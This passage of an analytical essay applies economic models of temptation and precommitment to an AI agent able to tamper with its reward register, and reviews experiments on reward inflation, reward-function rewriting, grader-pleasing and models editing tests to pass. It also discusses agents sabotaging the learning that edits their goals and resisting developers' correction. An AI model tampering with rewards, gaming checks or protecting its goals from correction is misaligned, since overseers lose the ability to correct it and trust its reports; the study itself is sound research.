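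An agent that malfunctions 30 per cent of the time would value the menus in the same way. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2009), in *Temptation-Driven Preferences*, define temptation as a conflict the agent foresees between what it wants now and what it will desire later. They concede that other causes can lead to the same behaviour, so behaviour alone cannot prove that an agent was tempted. With a machine, an engineer could at least vary the reward it gets from tampering. Malfunctions would happen as often as before, but tampering driven by reward should become rarer as that reward falls.

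Effort spent on resisting is the hardest of the three to find in a machine, where it would literally be computation. An agent that reasons in words might spend a tenth of its time considering the register and talking itself out of tampering, so that its work is worth 9 instead of 10. It would then prefer the lock. But Gul and Pesendorfer's self-control cost grows with the temptation: it is 7 when tampering has a v of 9, and would be 3 if tampering had a v of 5. If the agent spends the same time examining any extra option, even a button that does nothing, it would want to remove that button just as much, so its preference for the lock would come from the time it spends thinking and not from temptation.

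An ordinary reward learner that works gets the same reward whether the register is open or locked. Another way to get exactly Gul and Pesendorfer's cost is for an agent to also care about how far its reward falls short of the best reward on offer. It would value the menu at 10 with the register locked, because working would leave no shortfall, and at 3 with the register open, because working would fall short by 7. Many training methods do compare each reward with a baseline, such as the running average that Africa and Ting subtracted, but they use it only to steer training. Nothing in the standard methods guarantees that the agent would come to care about the comparison itself.

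Lipman and Pesendorfer also suggest that how hard it is to resist temptation could depend on the past. Resisting today might make resisting tomorrow harder, if willpower runs down with use, or easier, if it strengthens with use. Training could plausibly have either effect on an agent, depending on whether it rewarded the agent for resisting.

### Several routes to tampering

So far the agent has had one way to tamper, but a real system might be able to both overwrite its reward register and filter its sensors. In Gul and Pesendorfer's model only the most tempting option matters, so a second route that is just as tempting as the first does no further harm. Dekel and colleagues think this is too restrictive. Their dieter prefers a menu of only broccoli to one with broccoli and chocolate cake, and would rather have either cake or potato chips on the menu with the broccoli than both. She may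 not know whether she will crave something sweet or salty, or she may find two snacks harder to resist than one.

Both ideas carry over to the tampering example. Suppose there are two separate pulls. One has a strength of 9 towards the register and 0 towards the sensors, and the other has these two strengths reversed. Each pull has a strength of 2 towards work. The agent may expect to feel one pull or the other, with equal chances, or both together.

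| Kind of temptation | No route open | One route open | Both routes open |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pull, equally strong towards both routes | 10 | 3 | 3 |
| Either pull, with equal chances | 10 | 6.5 | 3 |
| Both pulls at once | 10 | 3 | −4 |

When both routes are open, an agent with a single pull would give up nothing for a lock on just one of them, because the other route tempts it just as much. If the agent is unsure which pull it will feel, a lock on one route is worth 3.5, and a lock on the second is worth another 3.5. If it feels both pulls at once, each lock is worth 7.

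The value of −4 is lower than the 0 that the same agent assigns to a menu that offers only tampering with the register. The agent would rather have tampering as its only option than face both routes and resist them. Dekel and colleagues find it odd that, in this version, a person who gives in to one temptation still loses utility from resisting the other. They add that this might happen anyway, for example because she feels torn over which temptation to give in to.

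Uncertainty also explains why people sometimes pay for a commitment they turn out not to need, or choose one that proves too weak. Dekel and colleagues argue that an otherwise rational person who knew exactly what would tempt her would make neither mistake. A learning agent that has never tampered would know even less about how strong the temptation will be, so it might easily choose the wrong commitment.

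A milder option can sometimes help. Suppose the developers give the agent a reward allowance, an approved button that pays a small reward but takes some time away from the job. Its u is 6 and its v is 7. For the Gul–Pesendorfer agent, adding the allowance to {work, tamper} raises the menu's value from 3 to 4, because the agent takes the allowance and then needs less self-control to resist tampering. Adding it to {work} lowers the value from 10 to 6, so the allowance is worth having only if the developers can't lock the register.

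The Gul–Pesendorfer agent knows that it will take the allowance whenever it can, so it values {work, allowance} at 6, the same as the allowance alone. If the agent expects to be tempted only half the time, {work, allowance} is worth 8, more than the allowance alone, and adding the allowance to {work, tamper} still raises its value from 6.5 to 7. Dekel and colleagues use an example with broccoli, frozen yogurt and ice cream to show that Gul and Pesendorfer's model cannot produce both gains at once. An agent that is uncertain about its temptation can have both, because it values the allowance as a compromise and also values the chance that it won't need one.

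### Resistance that weakens

In the models so far, an option that the agent never takes can make resisting more expensive, but it can't change what the agent chooses. Noor and Takeoka (2015), in *Menu-Dependent Self-Control*, drop this restriction. They multiply the cost of resisting by a factor ψ, which depends on the v of the most tempting item on the menu and never falls as that v rises:

W(A) = max over x in A of [u(x) − ψ(m) × (m − v(x))], where m is the largest v in A

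If ψ is constant, this is Gul and Pesendorfer's model. Otherwise, the agent maximizes u + ψ(m) × v, so a stronger temptation somewhere on the menu gives reward more weight in every comparison.

Suppose that ψ is 1/2 when the strongest pull on the menu is 7 and 1 when it is 9. With only work and the allowance available, working is worth 10 − 1/2 × 5 = 7.5 and the allowance is worth 6, so the agent works. If the agent can also tamper with the register, working is worth 10 − 7 = 3, the allowance is worth 6 − 2 = 4, and tampering is worth 0. The agent now takes the allowance, so the option to tamper changes its choice even though it doesn't tamper.

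A fixed-sum agent could not do this, because it ranks work and the allowance the same way whatever else is available. Such a switch would show that an agent does not have stable weights, and an engineer could look for one without offering any locks. It would not prove temptation, since other things can also make a choice depend on which options are available.

Noor and Takeoka's evidence comes from an experiment on people by the economist John List. One group had $10 each and could give up to $5 to someone who had $5. On average they gave $1. When people could also take $1 from the other person, few did, but the average gift fell to zero. Noor and Takeoka read this as a selfish temptation weakening the wish to share. The new option may instead have changed people's idea of what was decent, so that simply not taking anything seemed fair.

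*Uphill Self-Control* (Noor and Takeoka, 2009) instead makes each further bit of resistance harder than the last, which also makes halfway options more attractive. A menu can also strengthen self-control. Borah and Garg (2022) observe in *Reference-dependent self-control* that existing models explain only menus that undermine it. In their model, a person suffers psychologically when she gives in and chooses something completely opposed to what she would have committed to. An agent built this way might become more careful when it noticed an extreme way of tampering.

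If Noor and Takeoka's model does describe an agent, the people running that agent could misread its logs. Seeing that it often takes the allowance and never touches the register, they might conclude that the allowance is the problem and the register can stay open. But locking the register would send the agent back to work and raise the value of its menu from 4 to 7.5.

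## Whether removing the option is rational

The Strotz agent would give up 10 to have the reward register locked, and the Gul–Pesendorfer agent would give up 7. Giving up that much makes sense only if they can't get the same result by giving up less. An agent that foresees its own tampering might decide now not to tamper and then keep to that decision. Economists and philosophers disagree about whether that is a real alternative.

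### Planning around a change of mind

Strotz thought it was reasonable to accept a loss to remove a future option. Someone who has learned to distrust his future behaviour can precommit, which means making it impossible to depart from his plan later or penalizing himself if he does. Strotz took his own salary in twelve instalments instead of nine, giving up interest he could have used. He expected people to regret such arrangements later, at least for a moment, since otherwise the arrangements would have no purpose. If precommitment isn't possible, the person can use what Strotz calls consistent planning, which means giving up the plan he likes best and choosing the best of those he will actually carry out.

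*Naïve, Resolute or Sophisticated?* (Hey and Lotito, 2007) works through an example that the economist Peter Hammond gave in 1976. A man would most like to take a drug while it is harmless and then stop. Never taking it is his second choice, and addiction is his last. But once he starts, he will become addicted and prefer to carry on.

A tampering agent can face the same choice. Suppose its job would go better if it opened the reward register once to test it. Testing the register and going back to work is worth 12, working without the test is worth 10, and opening the register and tampering from then on is worth 0. Once the register is open, the agent will want to tamper rather than go back to work.

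| Planner | What it does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Opens the register, means to stop, and doesn't | 0 |
| Sophisticated, no lock on offer | Leaves the register alone | 10 |
| Sophisticated, buys a lock for 1 that closes after the test | Tests the register and goes back to work | 11 |
| Resolute | Tests the register and stops because it planned to | 12 |

The philosopher Edward McClennen used results like these to defend resolute choice. According to *The feasibility of resolute choice* (1990), a chapter of his book on the subject, an entrepreneur can sell his services to a sophisticated chooser for a modest fee. She will accept, even though she would do better in every outcome by acting as her own agent for free. An engineer who charges 1 for a lock plays the same role as this entrepreneur.

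McClennen's chapter also states the main objection, which is that people can make resolutions, but when the time comes they will choose as if they were facing the choice for the first time. Those who set out to be resolute will then behave like naive choosers. If so, nobody can get the 12 in the last row, and an agent that opens the register because it trusts its resolve gets 0.

Resolve could also be only partly reliable. If the agent keeps its resolution with probability q, opening the register without a lock is worth 12q. That is better than leaving the register alone when q is above about 83 per cent, and better than using the lock when q is above about 92 per cent. So even a planner who believes in resolve should use the lock unless its resolve is more reliable than that.

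### Should an agent keep a plan it no longer likes?

Even an agent that can keep to its plan may have no good reason to. McClennen and David Gauthier, another philosopher, hold that being rational means following whichever way of deliberating serves you best overall, even when it requires an act you don't prefer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) applies this view to Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A billionaire will pay you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon that will make you ill for a day. The money arrives before the time for drinking, so by then drinking gains you nothing. Gauthier and McClennen conclude that you should drink the toxin if you did well to adopt the plan to drink it, and many people find this absurd.

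Michael Bratman's version is milder. He thinks there is some rational pressure to keep a plan that has nothing wrong with it, and that a planner should consider how she will see matters at the end and generally avoid changes she will regret. This works well for someone who spends her retirement savings on trifles, but less well for an agent whose goal changes when it tampers, because that agent will be pleased afterward.

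Johanna Thoma develops this difficulty in *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* (2017). Her example is a person on a coffee break who would like to watch one television episode and then go back to work. She would rather watch none than two, but after the first episode she will want a second. If she is sophisticated, she foresees this and watches none. McClennen argues for resolve on the grounds that she prefers one episode to none before, during and after the temptation, so keeping a resolution to stop after one leaves her better off at every stage.

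Thoma replies that this treats the stages of one person as partners in a deal. If the stages are like separate people, the later one never agreed to anything. If they are one person who has changed her mind, her new preferences replace the old ones, and she has no more reason to honour the old ones than a farmer has to force help on a neighbour who no longer wants it. She thinks Gauthier's argument also fails, because the tempted person's preferences now favour a way of deliberating that allows the second episode.

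The case is easy if the person's underlying desires never changed and the craving only made her misread them, because resisting is then the best way to get what she wants. Thoma suggests that this may be why giving in so often seems irrational. She allows one other case, in which a person's desires leave open which of two rankings to have, and the person might then do well to pick one and stick to it.

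### Resolve in an agent that training rewrites

A learning agent's position depends on what the learning changes. Suppose that tampering strengthens the pull of reward but doesn't change the agent's goal in the world, as in Gul and Pesendorfer's model of addiction. The agent still has its original reason to work, so this is close to Thoma's easy case. But it may not act on that reason, because the planner's resolutions have no effect on a quick habit that sometimes takes over from the planner.

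Byrnes's planner is worse placed to keep its resolutions, because it has a single set of desires and the learning process edits all of them, including its desire to do so. *McClennen on Resolute Choice*, a chapter critical of McClennen, argues that carrying out an earlier commitment requires memory and a consistent way of evaluating things. The planner may remember that it resolved to stop after one test but no longer see any reason to stop.

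It therefore matters which resolution the agent makes. Byrnes expects a desire for tampering to grow out of rewards the agent has received, so an agent that resolves never to open the register can keep that resolution with the desires it has now. An agent that resolves to open it once and stop has to keep its resolution after an experience that undermines it. If training has rewarded the agent for keeping plans on many other tasks, the habit may be strong enough, but relying on it would be a risk. It is better for this agent to follow the sophisticated planner's advice and either leave the register alone or buy the lock.

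McClennen's argument doesn't address why the Gul–Pesendorfer agent needs the lock. This agent would resist the temptation even without the lock, but it would lose 7 by resisting. Being resolute would prevent that loss only if it also made resisting effortless.

### Insurance against accidents

An agent that has no conflicting desires at all may still have reason to pay. Suppose that a current-utility agent's work pays 1 per step and that it discounts the future by a factor of 0.99 per step, so its work is worth 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. A tampering button is within reach. The agent would never choose to press it, but at each step there is a 0.001 chance that it does so by accident, and a press ends all its work, including that step's. The value V of its position then satisfies

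V = 0.999 × (1 + 0.99V)

so V is 0.999/0.01099, or about 90.9. The agent would pay up to about 9 to have the button removed. Accidents happen only once in a thousand steps on average, but each one costs the agent its whole future, and an agent that cares more about the future would pay more. With a discount factor of 0.999, its work would be worth 1,000 without the button and about 500 with it.

This agent strictly prefers the menu without the button, as a tempted agent would, but it never wants to press the button and makes no effort to resist. It removes the button as insurance against a press, and would give up just as much to remove a button that stopped its work and gave no reward.

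A confirmation prompt would also distinguish the two. If the agent has to press twice and its slips are independent, the chance of an accident falls to one in a million per step and its position is worth about 99.99, so the prompt is nearly as good as removing the option. The prompt doesn't help the Strotz agent, which will want to tamper when the time comes and will confirm its choice.

*Addiction, Cognition, and the Visceral Brain* presents a model in which environmental cues lead the brain to represent a decision incompletely, so that an addict takes a drug by mistake while the underlying preferences stay the same. Such mistakes are harder to classify. Paying to avoid the cue would be insurance against them, but they would probably become more frequent as the drug became more attractive, as yielding to temptation does. A learned habit of tampering could work the same way.

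### What a lock costs

Strotz thought the puzzle was why people don't precommit more often. His answer was that they are uncertain about what they will want and what opportunities will come up, so they also want to keep their options open. He considered this motive overwhelmingly important. In 1979 the economist David Kreps formalized it as a condition on choice, under which a larger set of options is never worse than a smaller one it contains.

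In Stovall (2014), *Temptation with Uncertain Normative Preferences*, the same agent has a motive to remove options and a motive to keep them. A diner wants to eat the healthier of steak and pasta but doesn't know which that is, and she expects to be tempted by the other. A study due tomorrow morning will settle the question. She wants to commit to a dish tomorrow, after reading the study and before she gets hungry, rather than commit tonight or arrive at a restaurant that serves both.

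Suppose likewise that the Gul–Pesendorfer agent will learn tomorrow which job it has. There is a 20 per cent chance that the job is to repair the reward register, which the agent can't do if the register is locked. If the register is open, either job is worth 3 after subtracting the effort of resisting temptation. If it is locked, the ordinary job is worth 10 and the repair is worth 0.

- Locking the register today is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8.
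- Leaving it open for good is worth 3.
- Waiting for the news and then deciding is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 3 = 8.6.

The agent should wait if it can. If it has to decide today, it should lock the register unless the chance of a repair is above 70 per cent. The current-utility agent, which loses nothing by leaving the register open, should refuse a free lock if there is any chance of a repair, unless it is worried about accidents.

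These calculations assume that the agent can list what it might need the register for. Hammond (2026), in *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations in Enlivened but Truncated Decision Trees*, considers agents that can't. Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens safely, is usually cited as an example of planning around a change in one's tastes. Hammond uses the story to show that an agent can reason flawlessly within its model and still meet disaster if the model leaves out something important. His remedy is for the agent to put a rough value on the futures it has not worked out, as chess programs do when they stop calculating and score the position.

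An agent deciding whether to lock the register should allow for uses it hasn't thought of, which count against the lock, and for tampering routes it hasn't noticed, which count in its favor. Some of those uses will be other people's. Engineers may need the same access to fix a reward that was wrong from the start, and a lock that keeps the agent out may keep them out too.

### Doubts that arrive late

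An agent may also decline to remove the option because it has begun to doubt its goal. Kopylov and Noor (2016), in *Commitments and Weak Resolve*, describe a compulsive gambler who would rather see a film than gamble heavily. On his way out, he tells himself that a little recreational gambling is fine, or that he can easily resist once there. He goes to the casino and gambles heavily, as he routinely does. They describe this as a weakening of his resolve, by which they mean his clear view of his goals and temptations.

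One extension of Gul and Pesendorfer's model has three stages. The agent is clear-headed at the beginning, may be tempted when it chooses a menu, and may be tempted again when it chooses from the menu. Suppose tampering has a v of 15 and the pull of a menu at the middle stage equals the v of its most tempting item, which is one of the simplest forms the model allows. If the engineer offers the lock at that stage, the agent scores the locked menu at 10 + 2 = 12 and the open one at 0 + 15 = 15, so it refuses the lock and then tampers. Yet at the beginning it would have given up to 10 to have the engineer lock the register without asking again.

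At the middle stage the agent has the same scores as the fixed-sum agent, which actually prefers to keep the register open. An engineer who asks about the agent's preference only at that stage can't tell the two apart and should ask earlier. Strotz similarly suggested trusting people's judgement about how to divide their money between years that are still some way off.

But later doubts are sometimes right. Thoma mentions an example from the philosopher Chrisoula Andreou of a woman who resolves, after careful thought, to give birth without an epidural but asks for one during labour. Her later preference may express what she really cares about. Stovall's diner is unsure what is best, so she should keep her options open until she knows more. An agent that starts to doubt its goal may be rationalizing, or it may have noticed that its designers gave it the wrong one. A lock that it can't undo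 would be good if the agent is rationalizing, but bad if the goal is wrong.

### Locking the register or stopping the learning

An agent can also protect its goal from tampering by switching off the learning process that changes its desires. In the earlier example of an agent with ten jobs and a small chance of tampering at random, locking the register prevented a loss of about 24, of which 19 came from the change in desires. Switching off learning would prevent the same loss of 19. If installing the lock loses the agent 10 and switching off learning loses it 2, switching off learning is better, with a net gain of 17 rather than 14.

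Byrnes expects that by default his planner will sabotage the process that edits its desires as soon as it has the chance, since almost any goal is easier to achieve if nothing changes it. He feels the same way about some of his own desires. He wouldn't mind coming to prefer strawberry ice cream to chocolate, but he would mind very much if his brain gradually made him stop loving his children. The agent that stops learning and the realistic agent of Theorem 16, which declines to reset its goal, protect their goals for the same reason as the planner.

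Developers usually want the planner to leave the editing process alone. Byrnes thinks the planner could come to like and endorse the process, perhaps if the reward function is exactly right. If developers had tools to read the planner's model of the world, they might find its idea of the editing continuing undisturbed and make that idea extremely desirable to the planner. Byrnes is less optimistic about keeping the planner ignorant of the process or defending the process with computer security.

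Pope's trash-collecting AI has the same motive, since it would want to control the button to protect its values. In a footnote to *Reward is not the optimization target*, Pope calls this "convergent powerseeking, not reward seeking". The AI would protect its values about as well by destroying the button or putting it behind a lock that only the AI could open.

A request for a lock is therefore weaker evidence of good behaviour than it seems, because it could come from an agent that wants to be kept away from the register or from one that wants everybody else kept away. The engineer can ask the agent who should hold the key. An agent worried only about its own tampering should be content for the engineer to hold it, and may prefer that, since it would otherwise have to resist using the key. An agent protecting its goal from correction will object, though a clever one might accept the engineer's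 terms and wait. Some agents will have both motives.

### Satisfying the desire instead

The 2026 proposal that compared an AI's desire for reward to hunger instead leaves the route open. Under it, developers give the AI close to the full reward at the end of each task unless they catch it undermining their control, and they add a small bonus for good work. They can calculate the training update this reward would produce without applying it to the system in use, provided the AI doesn't care whether they do.

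In the original example, work has a v of 2 and tampering has a v of 9, so having to resist tampering lowers the open menu's value to the Gul–Pesendorfer agent by 7. If the developers add 7 to the reward for work, both options have a v of 9. The agent works, and the open menu has a value of 10, the same as the locked one, so the agent gains nothing from the lock. Adding only 4 would give the open menu a value of 7. Unlike the reward allowance, the extra reward takes no time away from the job, because the agent gets it for working.

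The payment has to stop if the agent tampers. If the agent could collect it anyway, the v of tampering would rise to 16, and the gap would be 7 again. A lock works without anyone having to detect tampering, and it works even if the agent doesn't trust its developers. Payment works only if the agent believes the developers will keep paying, and an AI has reason to be suspicious because its developers can shape what it believes.

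Giving an agent the reward it wants also works only if its desire is easy to satisfy. An agent that would not accept even a 1 per cent chance of losing a guaranteed reward is easy to satisfy, but one that always wants more is not. If the agent also has more ambitious aims that conflict with the developers', satisfying its wish for reward leaves it freer to pursue them. The agent may also become lazy. If the wish for reward kept it working after its code had failed the tests ten times, it may now stop at the third failure.

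The agent in the repair example does clearly better when it is given extra reward. With the two pulls equal and the register open, the ordinary job is worth 10, and the repair is also worth 10 if it brings the same extra reward. Waiting to decide about the lock was worth only 8.6. The extra reward also protects the agent's goal from the effects of tampering, so the agent has less reason to switch off its learning to protect that goal. It would still have Pope's reason to want the button, because the developers could use its learning to change its values.

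## What experiments on models and people show

Researchers have given trained systems opportunities to tamper, or to do something close to it, and recorded how often the systems took them. Economists have offered people the chance to give up a tempting option in advance. No published experiment seems to combine the two by asking a model whether it would rather not have the chance to tamper, although most of the methods needed already exist.

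### Models that grade their own work

Africa and Ting tested whether training leads a language model to inflate its own reward. They used Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, both small by current standards. The models judged whether film reviews were positive, did single-digit arithmetic, and summarized news articles in one sentence. An outside check scored every answer. For summaries it used ROUGE, which measures word overlap with a reference summary.

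Africa and Ting trained each model under three reward conditions, for 500 rounds each:

- In the control condition, the reward was the outside score.
- In the honest condition, the model also graded its own answer from 0 to 1, but the reward was still the outside score.
- In the self-grade condition, the model's own grade was the reward.

On summaries, Llama's reward in the self-grade condition rose to about 0.95 while its outside score stayed near 0.05. In the control condition, both were about 0.20. Africa and Ting define grade inflation as the average self-grade minus the average outside score. For summaries, it was about 0.55 when the grade didn't count and 0.92 when the grade was the reward. The models already overrated their summaries a good deal, and making the grade the reward added about 0.37.

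Inflation on the film reviews was only about 0.20 in the self-grade condition. In the honest condition, it was near zero or negative for both reviews and arithmetic. Africa and Ting suggest that a guaranteed high grade is more attractive on an ambiguous task, where honest work is less likely to be rewarded. The scoring may also contribute. Training on the outside score brought Llama to only about 0.20, so a model that gave a decent summary 0.7 would count as overrating it by 0.5. Llama mostly abandoned its tasks in the self-grade condition, but Mistral still got 75 per cent of its arithmetic right while inflating its grades.

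Africa and Ting also prove that tampering earns the most reward in this kind of setting. Suppose that tampering is always available and gives a reward of 1 per step, while honest work gives at most r, where r is less than 1. An agent that tampers forever gets a total discounted reward of 1/(1 − γ). If it works for one step and then acts optimally, it gets at most r + γ/(1 − γ), which is lower by at least 1 − r. The best policy therefore tampers at every step, however patient the agent is. Ring and Orseau's argument is the same, except that it includes uncertainty about whether there is a box.

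The proof identifies the policy that earns the most reward, and the experiment shows training moving a model towards it. Neither shows that the model wanted reward. The honest and self-grade conditions used the same self-evaluation prompt, which didn't tell the model whether its grade counted. The difference came from the training updates, which reinforced any grade above the running average, along with the answer that came with it, good or bad. Once nearly every grade was about 0.95, so was the running average, and the updates became so small that they did almost nothing to improve the summaries. A model could learn to give itself high grades this way without having any concept of reward.

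The models also couldn't choose between an honest source of reward and a tampered one, because every reward in the self-grade condition came from the model's own grade. So the experiment can't show which they would have preferred, or whether they would have given up the power to grade themselves.

### A button that ruins learning

The agents in *Satisfied, Not Solving* could earn reward either by doing a task or by tampering. On a small grid, an agent had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, for a reward of up to 1 that shrank the longer it took. The agent also had three artificial needs, for new views, for picking things up and for opening doors. Each need started at 0.5 and usually grew over time. The agent's drive was the sum of their squares, which started at 3 × 0.5² = 0.75. The agent gained reward equal to any fall in the drive and lost reward equal to any rise, so the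 needs could never add more than 0.75 in total. A tampering button set all three needs to zero.

Agents without the button learned the task in 71 of 80 runs, compared with 2 of 80 for agents with it. On a second task, the numbers were 20 of 20 and 0 of 20. On every layout checked, finishing the task was worth more than the 0.75 reward an agent could get without finishing it, so tampering instead of working did not earn the most reward. The best policy would press the button once or twice and still reach the goal. The agents with the button learned very little, and their actions stayed close to random.

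Penalizing tampering helped the agents learn the main task. They learned it in every run with a penalty of 0.1 per press, but in only 3 of 20 runs with a penalty of 0.01. In a simplified version of the task, an ideal agent would stop pressing once the penalty exceeded about 0.011, at least when its needs grew slowly.

The free button was worth only about 0.01 to an ideal agent in that simplified version, but the agents that had to learn would probably have collected more reward without it. That is a good reason for an engineer to remove the button, and an agent that foresaw how badly it would learn would agree. It wouldn't make the button a temptation, though, because the harm came from how the agents learned and would have occurred even if they had only one motive.

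### Models that follow the grader

Language models also exploit flawed rewards without further training. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, rewrote a standard set of gridworld safety tests as text. Each test has a reward that the agent can see and a hidden measure of what the designers wanted. Leading and mid-sized models scored well on the visible reward and worse on the hidden measure. Some behaviour that looked safe came from misunderstanding the task. Reinforcement learning widened the gap, because the models were competent enough to find a rewarded behaviour early and settled on it before discovering safer alternatives.

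Few experiments have given a language model a direct way to change its reward. In an early one, *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Carson Denison and colleagues trained models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to game. Some of the models then rewrote their own reward function, which they had never been trained to do. According to *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), this happened in fewer than 1 per cent of cases, under training conditions that might not arise naturally. Retraining the models not to game the easier tasks did not eliminate the tampering, and neither did training them to be harmless.

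The best recent evidence is about whether models care about reward, not whether they tamper with it. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied models that try to please their grader, the automated process that scores their answers in training. These models are hard to identify because they behave just like well-meaning models whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed what the models believed about the grader.

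Højmark and colleagues wrote thousands of fictional documents, such as memos and news articles, and trained two copies of a model on them. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost, while the leadership of OpenAI, the company that built the model, wants honesty. The other learned the reverse. Both copies then got a programming task in which they had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish only by breaking the promise. If the model cares about the grader's approval, the two copies should behave differently.

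They did this with versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of reinforcement learning, before any safety training. An early version broke its promise 40 per cent of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 24 per cent when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87 and 9 per cent, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. A second test, which involved falsifying reports, showed a similar change.

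Højmark and colleagues also tested harmless matters of programming style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. As training went on, the models increasingly followed the grader when its supposed wishes conflicted with those of users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. They changed much less when the conflict didn't involve the grader, so it is unlikely that they had simply become better at absorbing the documents.

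Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models they had trained to please a particular party, and it usually identified the right party. Compared with the original model, it also found a larger effect in a model that Redwood Research had trained on programming tasks that rewarded cheating. On one style test, beliefs about the grader shifted behaviour by an average of 33 percentage points in the original model and 86 in Redwood's.

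Højmark and colleagues summarize similar evidence from developers' reports. Anthropic monitored the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 during training. In about 5 per cent of sampled episodes, it found signs that the model was thinking about a grader even though neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned one. In Claude Fable 5, such unwritten reasoning became more common as training went on, and suppressing the internal representation of the grader lowered the reward the model received. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same set-up.

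These results suggest that the desire for approval can be stronger than the weak, secondary values around reward that Turner expected, at least on programming tasks. But Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking whether it wants approval for its own sake or uses approval to protect another goal, such as avoiding modification. The results also don't show tampering, because a model that pleases the grader leaves it intact.

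The o3 results come from one training run and mostly from short tasks. Training on the documents might also have changed the models in unintended ways. Each copy had only one set of beliefs at a time, so the experiment shows how much weight the models gave to the grader, but not whether they would have preferred to be free of its influence. The fixed-sum agent and the Gul–Pesendorfer agent could both produce the same gap.

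### What models say and what they do

*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (Ozer and Nti, 2026) compares what models say about taking shortcuts with what they do when one is available. Ozer and Nti gave seven models workplace dilemmas, each with an honest option and a shortcut. Answering as themselves, the models took the shortcut only once in 700 dilemmas. When the prompt told them to imagine having human impulses, they took it 64 times in another 700. Ozer and Nti stress that they do not claim the models feel temptation.

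In a second study, Ozer and Nti gave models 20 small programming tasks, each with five tests. In each task, one test contradicted the written specification, so no honest solution could pass all five. The researchers told the models to follow the specification and not to edit the tests, and said the task would be accepted when every test passed. An attempt counted as cheating if the model edited the tests or broke the specification to pass the faulty test. Each model made 120 attempts.

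| Model | Chose the shortcut in the dilemmas | Cheated on the programming tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 of 200 | 0 of 120 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 of 200 | 0 of 120 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 of 200 | 103 of 120 |
| Kimi K3 | 0 of 200 | 83 of 120 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 2 of 200 | 120 of 120 |

DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.7-Plus were the models most willing to choose shortcuts in the dilemmas. DeepSeek cheated in 65 per cent of its attempts and Qwen in 69 per cent. Ozer and Nti added Gemini and Kimi after the planned study ended, so they treat the results for those two models as exploratory.

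The models tampered with the measurement itself, by editing the tests, in only 27 of the 467 dishonest attempts. In the rest, they satisfied a measure that was already wrong, like the boat that circled for points.

In 97 per cent of the dishonest attempts, the model's reasoning recognized the conflict between the test and the specification, and in 35 per cent it considered whether a grader or reviewer would notice. Ozer and Nti then added an instruction that the specification takes priority over a contradictory test and that the model should report the conflict. None of the seven models cheated in 280 further attempts. If a strong desire to pass had driven the cheating, at least some models would probably have continued. The original instructions didn't say which requirement came first, and the models that cheated seem to have resolved the ambiguity in favour of the score. However, the new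 instruction also told the models that reporting a conflict was acceptable, so it may have changed what they expected the evaluator to approve of.

The gap between the dilemmas and the programming tasks resembles a naive planner's mistake. If asked in advance, GPT-5.6 Sol might answer that it needed no lock and then cheat anyway. But its answers to the dilemmas may not have been predictions. A model can learn to give approved answers to hypothetical questions without learning how it behaves on actual tasks. The comparison is also limited because the two studies used different tasks.

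### What a model's patience can show

Ozer and Nti also tried to measure self-control directly, using a questionnaire that psychologists give to people. It has 27 questions, each offering a smaller sum of money today or a larger sum later. The answers give an estimate of k, the rate at which a person discounts delayed money. An amount A that arrives in D days is worth

A/(1 + kD)

today. Someone who finds $54 today and $55 in 117 days equally good has a k of about 0.00016, which is very patient. Someone who is indifferent between $11 today and $30 in a week has a k of about 0.25.

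All seven models were patient by default, with a typical k between 0.0003 and 0.006. Telling a model that it was under pressure multiplied its k by 2.8 in a new conversation, and by 12.6 when the model had just answered the questionnaire without pressure. Ozer and Nti conclude that a model treats a repeated question as a request for a different answer, so k reflects the conversation more than a stable trait.

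Other studies support this caution. *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?* (2023) found that the older models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 made less patient choices than people, and that their choices became more patient when the questions were in German or Mandarin. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026), a small model gave reasons for choosing $14 today and then answered "later".

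Even a stable k would not show that a model was tempted. Suppose an agent has a k of 0.25 and can choose between $11 today and $30 in a week. The later payment is worth 30/2.75, or about $10.91, so it takes the $11. If both payments are 30 days further away, the smaller one is worth about $1.29 and the larger one about $2.93, so it prefers to wait. It will change its mind as the dates approach, and if it foresees this, it will pay to have the $11 option removed. An agent that discounts at a constant rate might also take the $11 today, but it would make the same choice however far away both payments were, so it would have no reason to have the option removed.

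The questionnaire can't tell these agents apart, because every question includes a payment today. To distinguish them, an experimenter would have to offer the same pair of payments at different distances from the present. The models also received no money. A tampering option needn't involve any delay, so even a perfectly patient agent might find it hard to resist tampering with its reward register.

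### People who gave up a story

The story experiment in *Eliciting Temptation and Self-Control Through Menu Choices* measures temptation more directly. The economist Séverine Toussaert brought 120 people into a laboratory at New York University and asked each to write down a strange event from their life. An assistant chose the most entertaining story, and the experimenter read it in front of everyone and looked surprised. Participants then spent up to an hour watching a number that changed every second. At five random moments, they were asked for the last number they had seen, and they earned $2 for each correct answer. Anyone who read the story during the task would be paid for only four answers.

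Participants ranked three menus: the task without access to the story, the task with the story guaranteed, and a free choice during the task. Half the time, participants got the free choice regardless of their ranking. Otherwise, the computer drew a menu at random, with better odds for menus they had ranked higher. This gave participants a reason to rank the menus honestly.

She then asked them either how much they would pay, up to 50 cents, or how many extra minutes they would spend on the task to get a higher-ranked menu. She also asked them to guess whether someone with the same ranking would read the story, and paid them if they were right.

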